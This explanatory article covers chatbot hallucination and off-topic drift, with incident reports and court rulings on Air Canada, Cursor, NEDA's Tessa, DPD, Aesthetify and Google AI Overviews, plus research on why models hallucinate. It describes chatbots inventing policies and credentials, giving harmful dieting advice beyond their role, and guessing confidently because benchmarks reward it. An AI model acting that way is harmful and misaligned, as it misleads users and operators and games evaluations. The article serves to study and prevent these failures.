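# Hallucination and Off-Topic Drift in Chatbots, and the Safeguards Used in Health and Other Sensitive Fields

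## What do "hallucination" and "off-topic drift" mean in a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Many chatbots that companies, hospitals and public agencies now offer run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. The same model can explain a court ruling, write code or plan a holiday. The organisation that deploys it (the operator) usually wants it to do only a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions about a loan or booking a doctor's appointment.

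A hallucination is a statement that a chatbot presents as fact even though it is false or nothing in the model's sources or training supports it. Off-topic drift is a departure from the subject, task or role that the operator assigned, either in a single reply or gradually over a long conversation. Both failures are common, and either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

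### How a chatbot produces a reply

A hypothetical clinic puts a chatbot on its website to handle appointments. The clinic first writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. In it, the clinic tells the model to book, move and cancel appointments and to answer questions about opening hours and what to bring, but not to diagnose, interpret test results or give advice on medicines. The chatbot's scope is the set of questions and kinds of reply that the clinic allows. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar prompt for a test chatbot named MediScheduler.

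When a patient types a message, the software around the model may first check it with an input filter, such as one that looks for out-of-scope requests. Many systems then search a collection of documents, perhaps the clinic's page of practical information, for relevant passages and have the model answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software combines the system prompt, the conversation so far, any retrieved passages and the new message into one long text and passes it to the model.

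The model calculates the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in a 2024 risk profile of generative AI that this kind of prediction can produce text that is accurate, wrong or self-contradictory. The basic loop neither checks whether a sentence is true nor enforces the system prompt. The clinic's instructions shift the probabilities, but so does a patient's insistent question a few lines later.

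An output filter may then inspect the finished reply. This filter is one kind of guardrail, which is any mechanism around or inside a model that blocks, changes or redirects a message or a reply. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the guardrail compares the reply with preset rules, lets it through if it complies, and otherwise blocks it or shows a preset warning. *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's guardrail software, also lists checks on the retrieved passages, the course of the dialogue and the model's use of outside tools, which at the clinic would include the booking calendar.

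### The main types of hallucination

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chatbot whether the clinic opens on Saturdays. The information page given to the model says the clinic is closed at weekends, yet the chatbot replies that it opens on Saturday mornings. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. If the chatbot adds that patients can park free behind the building, and the page does not mention parking, that is an extrinsic hallucination. The claim may be true, but the source neither supports nor refutes it.

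These terms date from a time when language software mostly turned one text into another. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers in 2019 applied "hallucination" to machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. In work on automatic summaries, the word came to cover any passage that the source document does not support, even if it is true. Once models began to answer questions without a source text, many authors extended the word to any fluent statement that is factually false.

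That history explains another common division, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) presents alongside the older pair. A factuality hallucination is false about the world, while a faithfulness hallucination departs from the text or instructions the model received. A reply can be one without being the other. If the clinic's page gives the wrong closing time, a reply that repeats it is only a factuality hallucination, and a reply that gives the right time from the model's training is only a faithfulness hallucination.

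A chatbot can also cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found this far more often than invented references in *HALLUHARD*, a test with 950 opening questions in law, research, medicine and coding. Outside the coding tasks, they told models to cite a source for each factual claim, then checked whether the source existed and whether its text supported the claim. One model cited a real paper for the statement that a certain question set covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. The clinic's chatbot would make the same mistake if it cited the real information page for Saturday hours that the page does not contain. A patient who only confirms that the page exists will not notice the error.

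### Where authors disagree

Liu and colleagues begin with an example in which a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would probably call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge would probably call it correct.

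*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If it answers "Tokyo", the answer is false but consistent with its training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. If a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* also keeps the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changes what they cover. Extrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the training data, while intrinsic ones can include content that the input neither supports nor contradicts.

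Fan and colleagues accept most of this, and also exclude errors of reasoning, stale training data and failures of the search step. They object that consistency with training data is hard to test. *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, but a model may have learned a fact elsewhere. Fan and colleagues therefore ask for citations. This seems a reasonable fix, though it changes what the test measures, because a model that knows a fact but cites the wrong source now fails.

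Liu and colleagues prefer that every tester state the choices openly. A tester specifies a reference world *W* (the source that determines what is true, such as a document, a database or the real world), a view *V* (the part of *W* available to the model) and a conflict policy *P* (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Each claim *c* in a reply to an input *x* then receives a value *T*(*x*, *c*) of true, false or unknown, and the reply contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. At the clinic, *W* might be the information page, *V* the passages retrieved by the search, and *P* the rule that the page overrides the model's memory. The claim about Saturday opening is then false. The claim about free parking is unknown, so it is not a hallucination under this definition, but Fan and colleagues would count it as one if nothing the model learned supports it either.

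These differences change the published rates considerably. A tester might collect 100 statements from the clinic's chatbot and find that five wrongly contradict the information page, ten concern matters that no source covers, and five faithfully repeat an outdated entry on the page. The rate is 5 percent if the tester counts only contradictions of the page, and 15 percent if the tester counts every unsupported statement. If the tester checks against the clinic's real arrangements, the rate is at least 10 percent, and could reach 20 percent if all ten unsupported statements are false. The rate also depends on the unit counted. Fan and colleagues report the share of claims in law, research and medicine but the share of whole replies in coding. A reply with one false claim among five scores 20 percent by the first method and 100 percent by the second. Liu and colleagues ask what it can mean,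 under these conditions, to say that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%".

Health research also lacks an agreed definition of hallucination. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) reviewed 21 sources, only five of them empirical, and found no consensus on the term or on a working definition. The differing definitions were one of the reasons they did not pool the results. Some medical authors also include harm in the definition. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* cites a definition that covers incorrect or misleading medical information that could damage clinical decisions or patients' health. That definition would include a true but misleading remark about a medicine but might exclude the clinic's wrong Saturday hours. The most useful approach to comparing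 tests is probably the one in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which sorts existing benchmarks by their definition of hallucination before drawing on their results.

Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences to mistake for real ones. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing a false memory without intent to deceive, though they concede that fewer people understand it. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, worry that the term stigmatises people who hallucinate, and propose "AI misinformation" instead. NIST adopted "confabulation" as its official term. de Boer, Ciampelli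 and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also favour it for chatbots, but warn that chatbots resemble patients in observable behaviour and not in mechanism, since a model has no personal memories with gaps to fill.

Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" would not settle the definition, because sources also define "confabulation" differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random number used to choose words. In its example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar, incorrect one. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time is not confabulating by this definition, but it is by NIST's, which includes any confidently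 stated false content. "Hallucination" remains the usual word in research, and its breadth is at least well known.

### Three forms of off-topic drift

The easiest form of off-topic drift to recognise is an answer to an unrelated question. For example, a patient asks a clinic's chatbot for a pasta recipe or help with algebra homework, and the chatbot answers. The answer may be excellent, but the clinic did not deploy the chatbot for such questions, has not tested it on them and may not want its name on the answers.

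A chatbot can also drift gradually over many turns, with no single message marking the change. A patient moves an appointment, mentions sleeping badly, then talks about a divorce, and ten messages later the scheduling assistant is acting like a counsellor. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some evidence on how this happens. In its experiments, one model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several domains, while the internal activity of another model, Qwen 3 32B, was used to measure how far it moved from its usual assistant character. Without anyone trying to push it, Qwen moved furthest in philosophical conversations and those resembling therapy, and hardly at all in coding and writing. It had no system prompt, so the results measure drift from its default character, not from a scope set by an operator. They still suggest that a clinic should worry more about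 patients confiding in its chatbot than about unrelated requests, such as asking for a recipe.

The form of off-topic drift that matters most in health occurs when a chatbot stays on the subject but goes beyond its role. For example, a patient booking a visit for headaches asks what might be causing them, and the chatbot replies that the symptoms point to migraine. It has gone from arranging care to giving a diagnosis. A filter that looks only for unfamiliar topics is unlikely to catch this, because legitimate bookings often mention symptoms. The boundary also depends on the operator. A hospital might allow a chatbot for its own doctors to suggest diagnoses, and the same reply would then be in scope, although its accuracy would be the same.

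Some definitions of hallucination include off-topic drift. NIST's "confabulation" includes outputs that diverge from the prompt, and *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* includes content irrelevant to the current task. The definition affects the reported rates. *Psychological First Aid by AI* reports hallucinations in nine of 49 answers from ChatGPT-4 and 24 of 49 from Gemini in disaster scenarios, but its count includes unrequested guidelines and scripted role-play as well as invented names and wrong locations, so these rates do not measure false statements alone. Liu and colleagues make a more useful distinction. They limit hallucination to a wrong picture of the world, and treat a system that has the facts right but ignores its instructions as a different kind of error.

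### Four replies from one chatbot

Two questions to the clinic's chatbot can show every combination of hallucination and off-topic drift. The clinic is closed on Saturdays, and the chatbot's system prompt prohibits advice on medicines.

| Patient's question | Content of the reply | True? | In scope? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the clinic opens on Saturday | It is closed at weekends; Monday at nine is free | Yes | Yes | None |
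| Whether the clinic opens on Saturday | It opens from nine to twelve | No | Yes | Hallucination |
| Whether antibiotics help against a cold | They do not, because viruses cause colds | Yes | No | Off-topic drift |
| Whether antibiotics help against a cold | A five-day course will clear it up | No | No | Both |

A filter that recognises questions about medicines would stop both antibiotic replies before the model generated any text. It would not stop the invented Saturday hours, because the chatbot is meant to answer questions about opening hours. Comparing each statement with the information page would catch that error. The two checks usually run at different points in the system. NVIDIA's *Rails Overview* lists topic control among the checks that run before the model and fact checking among those that run after it.

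A strict comparison with the information page would also block the true statement about antibiotics, because the page does not mention them. However, this safeguard can catch both hallucination and drift only while the document collection is small. Once someone adds a patient leaflet on colds, the statement has a source and passes the check, even though the system prompt still forbids it. Fact checking also doesn't help much with the chatbot that has started acting as a counsellor, because its replies may consist of sympathy and questions, with almost no factual claims to test.

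## What has gone wrong in chatbots already in use?

Chatbots in public use have both hallucinated and drifted off topic. Six incidents between 2022 and 2026 are documented well enough, in court decisions, operators' statements and press reports, to establish what the chatbot told people and what its operator did afterwards. The causes are harder to establish because operators rarely publish their system prompts or name the model they use.

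### Invented rules on refunds and logins

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a support chatbot that contradicted the airline's own website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule, that the airline accepts no claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and filed a claim on 17 November.

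Air Canada did not pay. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. A year later the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, mostly damages, plus interest and fees. The link is the only safeguard on record, and Moffatt had little reason to open it because the reply already seemed to answer the question.

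The Air Canada chatbot's error may not have been a hallucination, though people often cite it as one. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a security executive who does so. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the reply in advance and got the rule wrong. Either way, comparing the reply with the linked page would have exposed the error.

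The cause is clearer in the case of Cursor, a coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025, some users found that switching to another computer logged them out. One wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", which was an AI system. The email, quoted by eWeek, described a limit of "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Cursor had no such rule, and the logouts came from a bug.

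The user had asked about a real fault that the support system apparently had no information on. The system gave a reason that sounded like company policy, and users who believed it had grounds to leave. A useful reply would have admitted the gap and passed the question to an engineer. Goldman describes a "wave of cancellations" in *Fortune*, but the evidence is users' forum posts, and Cursor did not answer the magazine's questions. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for an incorrect reply from a "front-line AI support bot". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which draws on a report in The Register, adds that the company refunded the user, fixed the bug and began to label AI-written support emails. The label warns customers to be more careful but does not make the bot less likely to invent another policy.

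### Two chatbots that left their role after an update

In February 2022, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, began offering a chatbot named Tessa, which led users through Body Positive, a programme intended to prevent eating disorders. A WIRED report, copied in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, traces Tessa to a 2021 study. The chatbot in that study reduced women's concerns about their weight and shape, and may have reduced the onset of eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who co-wrote the study, designed the content, and Cass, a company formerly called X2AI, ran the software.

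The version of Tessa used in the research could only choose among prewritten replies. One of its creators told the US broadcaster NPR (WYSU, 2023) that the team had scripted everything because it did not think AI was ready for people at risk of eating disorders. In 2022, Cass carried out what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade", which included an "enhanced question and answer feature" based on generative AI. Tessa could then compose replies that nobody had written or approved.

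The consequences became public in May 2023. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA had just announced plans to replace its telephone helpline staff with Tessa, although NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, denied that the chatbot was a replacement. People who tried Tessa reported that it recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat. According to Futurism, it suggested cutting up to 1,000 calories a day. One tester, whose account is also in the AI Incident Database, received tips on limiting processed and sugary foods and asked whether this would help with losing weight. Tessa then returned to its text about Body Positive. Generated and scripted replies seem to have alternated within a single conversation, and a user would have had no obvious way to tell them apart.

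NEDA at first dismissed the complaint and later deleted its statement, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing its plans for the helpline.

Tessa's advice was off-topic drift because the chatbot went beyond its role, even though it stayed on the subject of food and weight. Health leaflets often advise people to eat less sugar, and a fact-checking program would probably have let that advice through. It was dangerous for Tessa's users because they were seeking help with eating disorders. The original safeguard, a fixed set of replies, would have prevented the problem, but the upgrade bypassed it.

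NEDA and Cass disagree about who allowed that to happen. Rauws told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson replied that Cass had never told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. In the longer version of the story on Michigan Public (2023), she added that the advice broke NEDA's policy and that the experts behind Tessa would never have scripted it. NEDA also contradicted Rauws's account of the contract in a statement to Cheddar, saying the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Even if Cass had the right to make the change, the 2021 study was no longer good evidence for Tessa's safety, because it had tested a chatbot without the generative feature. Someone needed to test the new version with questions about dieting before users asked them. The case later led researchers to propose rule-based safeguards for such chatbots.

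The parcel company DPD had a less serious failure in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a customer in London, was trying to find a missing parcel through DPD's support chatbot. He couldn't get an answer or a phone number, so he began to test what else the chatbot would do. It told him a joke, wrote a poem about how useless it was, and swore when he asked it to. Beauchamp posted screenshots, which spread widely. DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

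The incident showed that DPD's chatbot had no effective limit on its subject or language. Beauchamp was plainly provoking it and nobody was misled about a parcel, but the weakness still mattered to DPD. A filter for requests unrelated to deliveries could have stopped the poem before the model wrote it, and a simple list of swear words could have stopped the swearing. It is unclear from DPD's explanation whether the update removed such controls or they had never existed.

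### A cosmetic practice's invented specialists

Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, Germany, offers minimally invasive cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors who appear in the media as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The chatbot on its website answered visitors' questions and booked appointments. On 3 April 2025, someone asked it whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it replied that they were. When asked which specialist title they held, it answered "aesthetic medicine". When then asked whether they were specialists at all, it said they were specialists in "aesthetic treatments". It ended all three replies with an offer to book an appointment.

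Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave its judgment on 12 May 2026. The association has published the judgment, which is an unusually detailed record of a hallucination in a health business.

Aesthetify told the court that its contractor had given the chatbot only the company's own material, such as website texts and frequently asked questions, in a searchable database. The association could not confirm this, but both sides agreed that the material contained no false claim about the two directors. The website had, however, advertised the genuine specialist titles of other current and former doctors at the company. The model may have attributed those titles to the wrong people, though the court did not investigate the cause. If Aesthetify's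 description is accurate, the chatbot gave three false answers in a row to the same basic question even though it had only correct documents to draw on.

After the association's first letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist doctor), and a filter that removes the word from replies. According to the judgment, the chatbot has since been unable to make such claims. The fix is simple and probably works for that one word, but it also prevents the chatbot from truthfully telling a patient that another doctor at the practice is a specialist. It would not catch the same false claim in different words, for example that Dr. Nick is a "certified plastic surgeon".

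### A search summary that accused the wrong publisher

Google's AI Overviews are short texts, written by a language model, that appear above the ordinary search results and link to web pages. They answer questions as a chatbot does, though they are not chatbots in the narrow sense. In January 2026 someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, which Google's search box had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place, and frequent name changes.

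Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that the overview had connected the publisher to other companies, although none of the linked pages did so. The page that Google listed first, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher. Google argued that customers had complained about the publisher online, some of them about subscriptions they had paid for and not received. Those complaints may explain part of the text, but not the connection to the other companies. Fan and colleagues tested for the same kind of unsupported citation.

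The publisher's lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the letter and referred them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning. But the publisher could not rely on that revision to last, and on 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims.

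The Munich court held that Google could reasonably have compared its own text with the pages it had used, without contacting anyone who wrote them. A hospital whose chatbot answers from a few hundred approved leaflets could make the same comparison far more easily. However, the ruling does not concern health, and its legal basis, a company's right to protect its reputation, would not help a patient who had followed false medical advice.

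### Who is liable for a chatbot's statements?

All three operators that went to court argued in some form that the statement was not really theirs. Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and counted the chatbot as one of them. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot.

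Aesthetify made the argument in more technical terms, saying that its chatbot calculated probabilities autonomously, so no human decision lay behind any particular answer. The Hamm court accepted that this might be true but found it irrelevant. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already decided that when software assembles a contract from a customer's answers, the company behind the software is the one acting. The Hamm judges applied the same reasoning to the chatbot, since Aesthetify had chosen to use it and could set limits on what it did. They treated Aesthetify's quick repair after the complaint as proof of that control. A prompt repair can therefore count against an operator by helping to show that it could have prevented the fault, although leaving the fault in place would hardly have helped Aesthetify.

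Google had a stronger precedent. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to harm, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Courts created this exception because nobody could use the internet without search engines, and no search engine could check every page it lists. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because users can manage without them and Google can check text its own system wrote. The judges added that a person harmed by an invented claim could not sue whoever wrote the linked pages, because those pages never made the claim. If Google were not liable either, that person would often have no remedy.

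The operators also argued that people know, or ought to know, that they must check what a chatbot tells them. Air Canada pointed to the correct page on its website, but the tribunal asked why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. The Munich judges observed that the overviews would lose most of their usefulness if readers had to check every link. The Hamm court said that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines are less prone to error. It cited no study for this, and the claim may become less true as people gain experience with chatbots. The court argued more persuasively that a company would have little reason to install a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

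In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper interprets the Canadian and Hamm decisions as signs that judges will hold chatbots to the same standards as fixed text on a website. That seems right, but those standards differed between the two cases. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless, that relying on the chatbot was reasonable and that doing so had cost him money. The German consumer association only had to show that the false titles could mislead patients into a decision they would not otherwise have made, even if no customer had been harmed. A patient seeking compensation for an injury would be closer to Moffatt's position, and would also have to prove that the chatbot's statement caused the injury.

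The Hamm court also considered what care an operator owes, in case a higher court rejects its main reasoning. It held that health businesses must meet particularly strict standards because mistakes in health have more serious consequences. Anyone considering a cosmetic procedure is likely to ask about the doctor's qualifications, so Aesthetify should have foreseen the question and made sure before launch that the chatbot answered it correctly. This modest requirement would oblige a clinic to test obvious questions, but not to anticipate every odd one.

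The court also held Aesthetify responsible for the work of the contractor that built the chatbot. Under this rule of German competition law, an operator in NEDA's position could not avoid an injunction by showing that its supplier had added the generative feature without permission. It might still be able to recover its losses from the supplier, depending on their contract.

The Air Canada decision does not settle whether a company can exclude liability in its contract terms, because the airline relied on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. The Hamm court did not decide whether a company is liable for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions. Its judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and Aesthetify had permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify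 GmbH* (2026). Google was also preparing an appeal that month, as So reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability, citing the Hamm and Munich decisions and earlier ones in Frankfurt and Hamburg. But four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) refused an injunction against AI-generated content about imitation perfumes. The Berlin claims rested on trade mark and competition law, so the two rulings do not directly contradict each other. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the patent law firm Grünecker, presents them as two sides of an emerging debate. Until the Federal Court of Justice rules, that description is probably safer than Vetrugno's.

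### Where a safeguard could have acted

These six incidents do not show how common such failures are. Each became public because somebody kept a screenshot, complained where it would be noticed or went to court, and most involved a well-known company. A patient who receives a false but plausible answer may never notice it. A failure rate cannot be calculated either, because none of the operators published the number of conversations in which its system had answered correctly. Google told reporters that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate, in a statement quoted by Security Management, but gave no figure. The incidents are also a poor guide to how severe the harm can be. The harm recorded here is mostly to money, reputation and trust, but a man who consulted ChatGPT about replacing table salt developed bromide poisoning.

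The incidents are more useful for seeing where in a system a check was missing. The table groups them by type of failure.

| Incident | Failure | Where a safeguard could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | False statement; a hallucination only if a model wrote it | Before sending: compare the reply with the linked page |
| Cursor, 2025 | Hallucination | Before sending: check the reply against actual policies, or pass the question to a person |
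| Aesthetify, 2025 | Hallucination | Before launch: test obvious questions; before sending: compare the reply with the doctors' profiles |
| Google AI Overviews, 2026 | Hallucination with real but unsupportive sources | Before display: compare each claim with the linked pages; after a complaint: correct the text |
| Tessa, 2023 | Off-topic drift beyond the chatbot's role | At the upgrade: require NEDA's approval and new tests; before sending: allow only approved replies |
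| DPD, 2024 | Off-topic drift into unrelated requests | Before the model answers: filter by topic; before sending: filter offensive language |

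## Why do language models state falsehoods, and how often?

Even a language model that learns only from true sentences can be expected to produce some false ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derive this mathematically and argue that the usual tests of AI models perpetuate the problem. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

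Developers train a chatbot's model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the result is called a "base model". In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions usefully and, ideally, to stop stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give a different explanation for falsehoods at each stage.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Suppose someone mixes valid statements with an equal number of random false ones and asks a program to sort them. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any base model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. The program accepts a statement if its probability is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. A model that rarely produced errors would therefore also sort well, and where nobody could sort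 well, the model has to make errors. In symbols:

*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

- *err* is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- *m* is the share of statements that the sorter puts in the wrong group.
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model could plausibly produce.
- *δ* is the difference between how often real text and the model's own output fall among the statements that the sorter accepts.

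The proof counts the sorter's mistakes. The sorter accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Suppose it wrongly accepts a tenth of all the false statements. Each of these has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. Suppose it also wrongly rejects a tenth of the true statements, weighted by how often people write them. If *δ* is small, the model generates rejected statements about as often as people write them, so they make up about another tenth of its output. Few of these outputs can be true, because there are only |*V*| true statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The model therefore errs at least about 20 percent of the time, roughly twice the sorter's 10 percent error rate on its test.

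Birthdays show how severe the limit can be. For each person, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. If the training text does not contain someone's birthday, the model cannot infer it from other people's birthdays. The sorter can then do little better than guess at random, *m* approaches one half, and a model that always names a date will nearly always be wrong.

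The remaining term, *δ*, measures calibration error. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which the forecast was 70 percent. Pretraining pushes a model toward good calibration, because whenever *δ* is above zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained version was less so.

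"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also derives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, based on how many appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in that text give a birthday mentioned nowhere else in it, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. When many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

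The exact floor is lower because the theorem subtracts *δ* and two correction terms. One correction term, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, shrinks as the number of training statements *N* grows. With perfect calibration, the floor is about 19 percent for a billion birthday statements but about 8 percent for a million, so the theorem gives a much weaker bound for small collections.

Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts repeat it. For the same reason, a model will probably be more reliable on whether antibiotics cure colds, which thousands of pages explain, than on whether a particular clinic opens on Saturdays, which perhaps one page mentions.

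Language models also make errors that don't involve rare facts. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1. The model receives the word in fragments such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spells the word letter by letter and answers correctly. Base models also repeat errors from their training text and fail more often on questions unlike any in it.

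### Why the usual tests reward guessing

Post-training removes some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It could also teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked about obscure birthdays. Kalai and colleagues think that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage such answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

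Under such grading, a wrong guess scores no worse than an abstention. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being right about a clinic's Saturday hours. Its expected score is 0.6 points if it answers and zero if it abstains. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so a developer who wants to lead the rankings has a reason to prefer the model that guesses.

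Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score is *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula.) The table shows a model's expected score for answering under this penalty.

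| Chance of being right | Expected score, usual grading | Expected score, *t* = 0.75 | Best choice at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | No difference |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | Abstain |

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. A model can then adjust to each threshold, whereas if the penalty is hidden, its developers have to guess how cautious it should be.

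Some exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers in this way. Researchers have also built hallucination tests that penalise errors. But these tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards, so Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they call such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

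### What the argument leaves open

The floor applies only to calibrated base models, so the argument does not prove that hallucinations are inevitable. For example, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be useless for most conversations. A finished chatbot can also get below the floor by abstaining, so the share of birthdays that appear only once in its training text does not measure how often it will be wrong.

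The argument that benchmarks contribute to hallucination is weaker than the argument that pretraining does. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best way to score well on the usual tests, but they do not report an experiment in which developers changed the scoring and the model then hallucinated less. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed explanation is that benchmarks influence developers' choices, which is plausible in a competitive industry but hard to observe from outside.

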